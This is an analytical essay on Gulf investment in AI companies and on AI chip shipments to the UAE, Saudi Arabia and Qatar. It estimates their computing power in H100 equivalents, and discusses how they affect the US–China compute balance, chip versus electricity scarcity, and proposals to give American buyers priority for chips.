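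Anthropic could probably do without money from the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. It had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It depends much more on American cloud companies. Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders, have together agreed to invest up to $73 billion, and will sell it at least $224 billion of computing power over the next seven to ten years. Either company could therefore put much more pressure on Anthropic than MGX could.

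OpenAI is more exposed to Abu Dhabi. The Emirati funds would own under 1% of the company but could provide a third of its new round. The same government's companies are also OpenAI customers and host Stargate UAE. None of these ties gives Abu Dhabi control, but together they would make it expensive for OpenAI to offend the emirate, for example by moving a planned cluster elsewhere. OpenAI's strong market position limits this influence. It was offering shares at a price it had set itself before finding a lead investor, which companies can do only when many people want to buy. OpenAI declined to discuss the round with Bloomberg. Publicly, it justifies working with the Gulf mainly by arguing that other countries should build on American technology.

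Gulf stakes in AI companies may have more effect in Washington, where officials must decide whether to renew G42's access to chips, than inside the companies. EnterpriseAM points out that AI has been holding up the American stock market, which gives the administration another reason to keep a large AI investor happy.

### How the money becomes computing power in the United States

A developer can use investment to buy or rent chips. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will cost about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the Emirati funds' $10 billion would pay for roughly 260 megawatts of equipped data centres, more than the 200 megawatts nearing completion in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI spent the money in the United States, the chips would need no export licence and would be outside the range of Iranian weapons.

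Gulf funds and companies also pay for American data centres directly. MGX was one of the first investors in the American Stargate project, and the UAE promised further investment under the 2025 framework. In May 2026 Core42 leased 20 megawatts of capacity in Minneapolis to add to its site in New York, and in June it borrowed $550 million from HSBC.

How much of this computing power the Gulf adds depends on what would have been built without it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's future computing commitments at about $800 billion, so a few billion dollars from MGX or Qatar makes little difference to what it can build. OpenAI could probably find other buyers for its shares, perhaps at a lower price. When chip factories are sold out, extra money mostly helps one American developer outbid another. Gulf money adds more computing power when it funds projects that have arranged their chips and electricity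 but lack a lender, or factories and power plants that will take years to finish.

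## How much computing power the Gulf shipments add, and to whom

If every Gulf project due to start by early 2028 opened on time and at full size, the region would have computing power equal to about 3 million H100s. OpenAI, probably the largest user among frontier developers, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But the world's stock is growing so fast that the Gulf would hold only 2% or 3% of it. Most of the Gulf chips are meant for American companies. How much these chips add to American computing power depends on whether those companies are short of chips or of electricity.

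### One unit for chips and megawatts

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100 equivalents. It divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the H100's figure, which is 1,979 trillion. A GB300 does about 5,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly 2.53 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses that ratio for the GB200 and groups the GB300 with it. The licences that G42 and Humain each received in November 2025 therefore convert as follows:

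35,000 GB300s × 2.53 = about 89,000 H100 equivalents

The 8-bit figure is a better basis here than the TPP-based figure of 133,000, because Epoch AI's estimates for countries and companies also use 8-bit performance.

H100 equivalents don't account for memory or the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Gulf data centres are filling up with new chips, so the measure probably understates how many users they could serve compared with older American data centres.

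Electrical capacity is a check on the chip counts. According to The National, Humain expects to run about 6,000 B300s on 14 megawatts, or 2.33 kilowatts each. Global AI (2026), Humain's American partner, is installing 7,000 GB300s on 16 megawatts in New York, or 2.29 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates 2.2 kilowatts per GB300, based on a server power draw of 1,944 watts per chip plus about 14% for networking and other equipment. The three figures agree to within about 5%.

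The usual figure for the first phase of Stargate UAE, 100,000 chips in 200 megawatts, seems a little high. At 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the phase would hold 86,000 to 90,000 GB300s. Epoch AI's estimate of 253,000 H100 equivalents may be 10% to 15% too high.

Later chips will provide more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's projection for the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE implies about 2,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,265 in the first phase. At that rate, the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips that Humain plans to install from mid-2027 would equal about 155,000 H100s.

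### Gulf capacity by stage and user

| Stage | American companies | Gulf companies | User undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Microsoft's cloud, number not published | Humain's B300 and AMD clusters, sizes not published | None confirmed |
| Delivered | 7,000 (Microsoft, by November 2025) | Humain's first Nvidia shipment, size not published | UAE shipment of May 2026, size not published |
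| Licensed | 473,000 (Microsoft 19,000, American-owned sites in Qatar 454,000) | 316,000 (Humain 89,000, Qai 227,000) | 89,000 (G42) |
| Announced, to start by early 2028 | 2.1 million (Stargate UAE 2.02 million, Humain's American client 110,000) | 58,000 (Humain's own cloud) | 110,000 (Nebius) |
| Announced, no firm date | 1.1 million (xAI's Saudi site) | | 8.8 million (rest of the Abu Dhabi campus) |

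All figures are in H100 equivalents. The rows overlap, so adding them would double-count some chips. For instance, G42's licensed chips may be among the first to go into Stargate UAE. The Qatari figures assume that all 300,000 approved chips are B300s, since the model is not public. The licensed quantity no longer limits imports by the UAE's approved entities, which have been able to import without licences since July.

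The upper rows of the table contain hardly any numbers, and none of the large ones. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) says the May delivery included CPUs (ordinary processors) as well as GPUs, but gives no quantity. TelecomTV confirms that Humain's Nvidia and AMD systems are serving customers, but doesn't give a count either. Epoch AI lists zero computing power at Stargate UAE, but its newest satellite image of the site is more than a year old. It expected the first two buildings to be operating by 1 December 2026, based partly on the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman that was more than a year late.

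The last row could change completely. It includes a Saudi site of at least 500 megawatts, which would be xAI's first major site outside the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. It leaves out Humain's plan for 600,000 chips, which overlaps with xAI's site and includes an unknown number for data centres in America. It also leaves out Humain's target of more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, reported by EnterpriseAM, because the target has no matching chip orders.

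The table sorts chips by expected user. Sorting them by owner would move 2 million H100 equivalents from the first column to the second, because G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. Both methods are valid, but for the next few years the lease to OpenAI matters more than who owns the chips.

Chips that go to an American company can help spread American models without giving the models' developer more computing power. Microsoft's chips in the UAE run OpenAI's models, but OpenAI cannot reassign those chips to research. Since the two companies renegotiated their terms in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

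Mixing up the stages can produce totals that are far too high. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by a data centre company, credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100 equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It also lists 6.4 gigawatts of capacity for the UAE, more than the entire planned campus in Abu Dhabi, so it presumably counts planned capacity as operating capacity.

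### Compared with the United States, China and the largest developers

| | H100 equivalents | Date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all AI chips sold | About 20 million | End of 2025 | |
| Chips in the United States | About 14 million | End of 2025 | |
| Chips in China, including smuggled ones | About 2 million | End of 2025 | 1.6–2.9 million |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | December 2025 | 1.25–2.19 million |
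| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | December 2025 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | December 2025 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | December 2025 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | December 2025 | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 0.25 million | December 2026, projected | |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 2.02 million | January 2028, projected | |

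The world total of 20 million comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Applied to the world total, those shares give about 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for May 2025, was three quarters for the United States and 15% for China. That estimate covered only large clusters, so the difference does not prove that China's share has fallen.

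Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in the Chinese total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations that chips were diverted from the legitimate supply chain and another from the volumes that Chinese dealers handle, and the two ranges overlap substantially. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The table's range for China reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

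The figures for developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives 90% ranges. They cover the computing power each company uses, regardless of who owns the hardware. The quality of the estimates varies. OpenAI published its own electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its spending on cloud services gives nearly the same result. The estimate for Anthropic relies largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI described its competitor to investors. DeepMind's range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between research and everything else.

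The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, less than a third of the world's total. National totals therefore include many chips used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos to show people.

The first phase of Stargate UAE would provide about 15% of the computing power OpenAI had in December 2025. That is three times the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 megawatts. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. If it grows only 2.5 times a year, OpenAI will have about 11 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, and the complete Stargate UAE cluster will provide a little under a fifth of that. If it keeps quadrupling, the share will be about 7%. OpenAI could survive losing either share, though losing a fifth would be painful.

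### Three ways to divide the Gulf's chips

Gulf capacity should be compared with what the United States and China will have by the time it opens. Computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 125 million at the end of 2027. A 72% American share of the 2027 total would be 90 million.

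China's total will probably grow more slowly, from 2 million to perhaps 5 million over the two years. Huawei might add 2 million. Smuggling, licensed imports and smaller Chinese chipmakers might add another 1 million, though that figure is little more than a guess.

The 3 million for the Gulf consists of the projects in the table due to start by early 2028, Microsoft's existing and licensed chips, and all the chips approved for Qatar. This is a high estimate, because Nvidia may take years to deliver the Qatari order and Stargate UAE has only two buildings so far.

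The last two columns show what the ratio of American to Chinese developers' computing power would be. The first is based on the assumption that the Gulf chips add to what the United States would have had anyway, and the second on the assumption that they would all otherwise have gone to American data centres.

| Users of the Gulf's 3 million | American total | Chinese total | Ratio if the chips are extra | Ratio if the chips come from American supply |
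|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Gulf sales | 90 million | 5 million | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 95% American, 5% Gulf | 92.9 million | 5 million | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 50% American, 50% Gulf | 91.5 million | 5 million | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| 90% American, 10% Chinese | 92.7 million | 5.3 million | 17.5 | 16.9 |

The American totals in the table assume that the chips shipped to the Gulf are additional to American supply. If those chips came out of American supply instead, the American totals would be 3 million lower in the three Gulf scenarios.

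Leaving half the capacity under Gulf control makes little difference to the ratio. It would matter more to the Gulf developers, who would have 1.5 million H100 equivalents, about as many as DeepMind had in December 2025. They could finish a training run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's in about six days. A shortage of computing power would no longer keep G42 or Humain from the frontier, although by then the largest American developers would probably have several times as much.

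Renting a tenth of the chips to Chinese developers has a bigger effect, though it involves only 300,000 H100 equivalents. Chinese developers have much less computing power to begin with, so the same number of chips increases their total by a larger percentage. When American developers have 18 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, moving a chip from an American user to a Chinese one changes that ratio 19 times as much as moving it to a Gulf user.

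The share that would cancel out the American gain is easy to calculate. If the chips are extra and American developers use all the rest, the ratio stays the same when:

Chinese share of Gulf capacity = Chinese total ÷ (American total + Chinese total)

With these totals the result is 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%. The formula does not depend on the size of the Gulf's capacity, so the percentage is the same for one building as for the whole campus. At the end of 2025, when the ratio was about 7 to 1, the result would have been 12%. The further ahead American developers are, the smaller the Chinese share that would cancel their gain. If the chips come from American supply, there is no gain to cancel, and any Chinese share lowers the ratio.

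Without a BIS licence, renting out 300,000 H100 equivalents would break the November rule on remote access. The limit is about 760 H100s for each data centre or linked group, so Chinese customers would need nearly 400 separate sites to stay within it. The third scenario therefore requires either a change of policy or a serious failure of enforcement. It also assumes that the Chinese developers could not have rented the same chips elsewhere. If they moved their work from Malaysia or Virginia to Abu Dhabi, their total computing power would not change.

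Such a cluster could be more useful to a single company than national averages suggest. A Chinese developer with 300,000 H100 equivalents in one place would have about half the computing power SpaceXAI had in December 2025. It could complete the same training run, using a thousand times the compute of GPT-3, in a month.

The overall ratio depends most on how much computing power China is assumed to have already. If China has 4 million H100 equivalents instead of 5 million, the ratio without any Gulf sales would be 22.5, and if it has 10 million, the ratio would be 9. That range is far wider than the differences between the Gulf scenarios. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the computing power China will own in 2026 is less than 5% of America's, but adds that Chinese companies also rent an unknown amount. Washington would therefore learn more about the race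 from better information on smuggling and renting than from an exact count of chips in the Gulf.

Of the factors that Gulf policy can influence, the Chinese share matters most. In the table, it changes the ratio by about 1.1, compared with 0.6 for whether the chips are extra and 0.3 for whether a Gulf company controls half of them. All three effects would be much smaller if the Gulf built only what is firmly under way. The first phase of Stargate UAE, Humain's October plan and Microsoft's chips total about 450,000 H100 equivalents, less than a sixth of the 3 million.

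### When a chip sent to the Gulf is lost to an American buyer

The first ratio column assumes that American companies are short of electricity for their chips, and the second assumes that they are short of chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) sets out a test for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China that also works for the Gulf. Making chips for a foreign buyer leaves fewer for American customers if the foreign and American orders need the same manufacturing inputs, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and American orders would otherwise have used it.

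The Gulf meets the first condition, since its buyers want the same new chips as American companies. But American customers lose less computing power, relative to the amount exported, than they do from sales to China. IFP calculates that the memory in 100,000 H200s could have gone into about 75,000 B200s, which are more than twice as powerful. Each H200 made for China could therefore deprive American customers of 1.7 times its own processing power, while a GB300 made for Abu Dhabi deprives them of at most one GB300.

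The evidence for scarcity was strong when IFP published its analysis in March 2026. All three major producers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their entire output for the year. Micron, one of the three, expected to meet only half to two thirds of customer demand for memory. TSMC had said orders for its 3-nanometre production were three times its capacity, and its advanced packaging was sold out until at least the middle of the year. Some customers were offering double the normal price. Nvidia's Jensen Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 but said "we are going to be short".

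An episode that month supports the third condition. Nvidia was waiting for Beijing to admit its H200s, so it reportedly moved production capacity to Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. American customers thus benefited from the delay to a large foreign order. The shortage has continued, and in November Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply.

But supply is growing quickly. Shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. At current growth rates, the world's manufacturers would sell about 75 million H100 equivalents during 2027. The Gulf's 3 million would be 4% of that, or two weeks of output. Even if every one of those chips would otherwise have gone to an American buyer, the average delay would be a matter of weeks. Small companies would probably wait longer, because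 hyperscalers place their orders first and can pay more.

### Evidence that electricity is the limit

Zanon puts the queue to connect to the American grid at about 2,300 gigawatts, with waits of years. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the queue consists of power plants and batteries, not data centres, and developers abandon most of these projects before building them. But a new data centre often depends on one of those power plants, or needs a large connection of its own.

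Sales of older chips are a less direct sign that buyers were short of space and electricity. Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 but only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to IFP, even though cloud companies had rented out all the ones they had and the rental price of an H200 rose by a quarter over the year. Companies with spare room and electricity might have been expected to buy more. A company with a fixed supply of electricity would rather use it for Blackwell chips, which by Epoch AI's figures provide about 75% more computing power from the same electricity. This is only a hint, because buyers may also have preferred Blackwell for its better value.

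Nvidia's own investments are stronger evidence. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for an OpenAI campus in Ohio (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment at first, with an option to extend it to 8 gigawatts, and the site should start opening in 2028. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will build and own the site. A chip company has little reason to guarantee another company's power payments unless it fears that customers will run out of places to put its chips.

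If American data centres received 72% of the chips sold in 2027, they would need roughly 24 gigawatts of new capacity for computing equipment that year. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, have 15.7 gigawatts in total. If American companies can't get the extra 24 gigawatts, the projection of 90 million H100 equivalents is too high, and sending chips to a country with spare power would increase the computing power available to American developers.

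So far, though, data centers have gone up faster in the United States than in the Gulf. While Abu Dhabi has been finishing its first 200 megawatts, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has reached 824 megawatts and about a million H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has nearly 1.5 million. The largest American developers have found ways to avoid the wait for grid connections, and smaller ones are unlikely to rent a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

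Chips were probably a tighter limit on computing power than electricity for most of 2026, and many of those shipped to the Gulf would otherwise have gone to American data centres. Electricity may become the tighter limit in 2027 or 2028, when most of the planned Gulf capacity is due. The later stages of Stargate UAE are therefore more likely to add to total computing power than the chips that have arrived so far. But they can relieve an American electricity shortage only if Abu Dhabi builds the new power plants they need in time.

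OpenAI may gain in either case. If G42 obtains chips that OpenAI could not have bought itself and leases them to OpenAI, OpenAI's total computing power rises even when chips are scarce. Some other buyer, quite possibly another American developer, then gets fewer chips. That would change the ranking of American companies more than the balance between the United States and China.

### The dispute over priority for American buyers

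In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Senators Banks and Warren to give American customers priority for AI chips. It passed the Senate but was dropped from the final defence bill. According to Eastland, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support.

The argument resumed at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, when Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat a bill that would have required that, and that Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang did not recall the remark, which he had made to reporters a year earlier, and said he did not know the bill's details.

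Nvidia's position was hard to reconcile with Huang's statement to investors in November 2025 that cloud GPUs were sold out. In a shortage, a priority rule takes chips from some buyers, which is why both sides cared about it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to many buyers in many countries, because it then depends less on a few hyperscalers, some of which design competing chips. American developers have no particular reason to share that interest.

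A priority rule would also have to define an American buyer. BIS's January rule on sales to China protects customers who use their chips in the United States. If Congress applied that definition to the Gulf, OpenAI's order for Abu Dhabi would rank behind a French company's order for Virginia. Supporters of the Gulf deals would have to prefer defining buyers by nationality, which favours American companies wherever they build. But G42 could then gain priority by leasing chips from an American owner or becoming an American company itself.

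As Eastland describes them, none of the three bills now attached to the defence package, including Banks's own AI OVERWATCH Act, gives American companies priority over buyers in the Gulf. BIS's supply test doesn't cover the Gulf either, so Nvidia can decide whether a GB300 goes to Abu Dhabi or Texas first.
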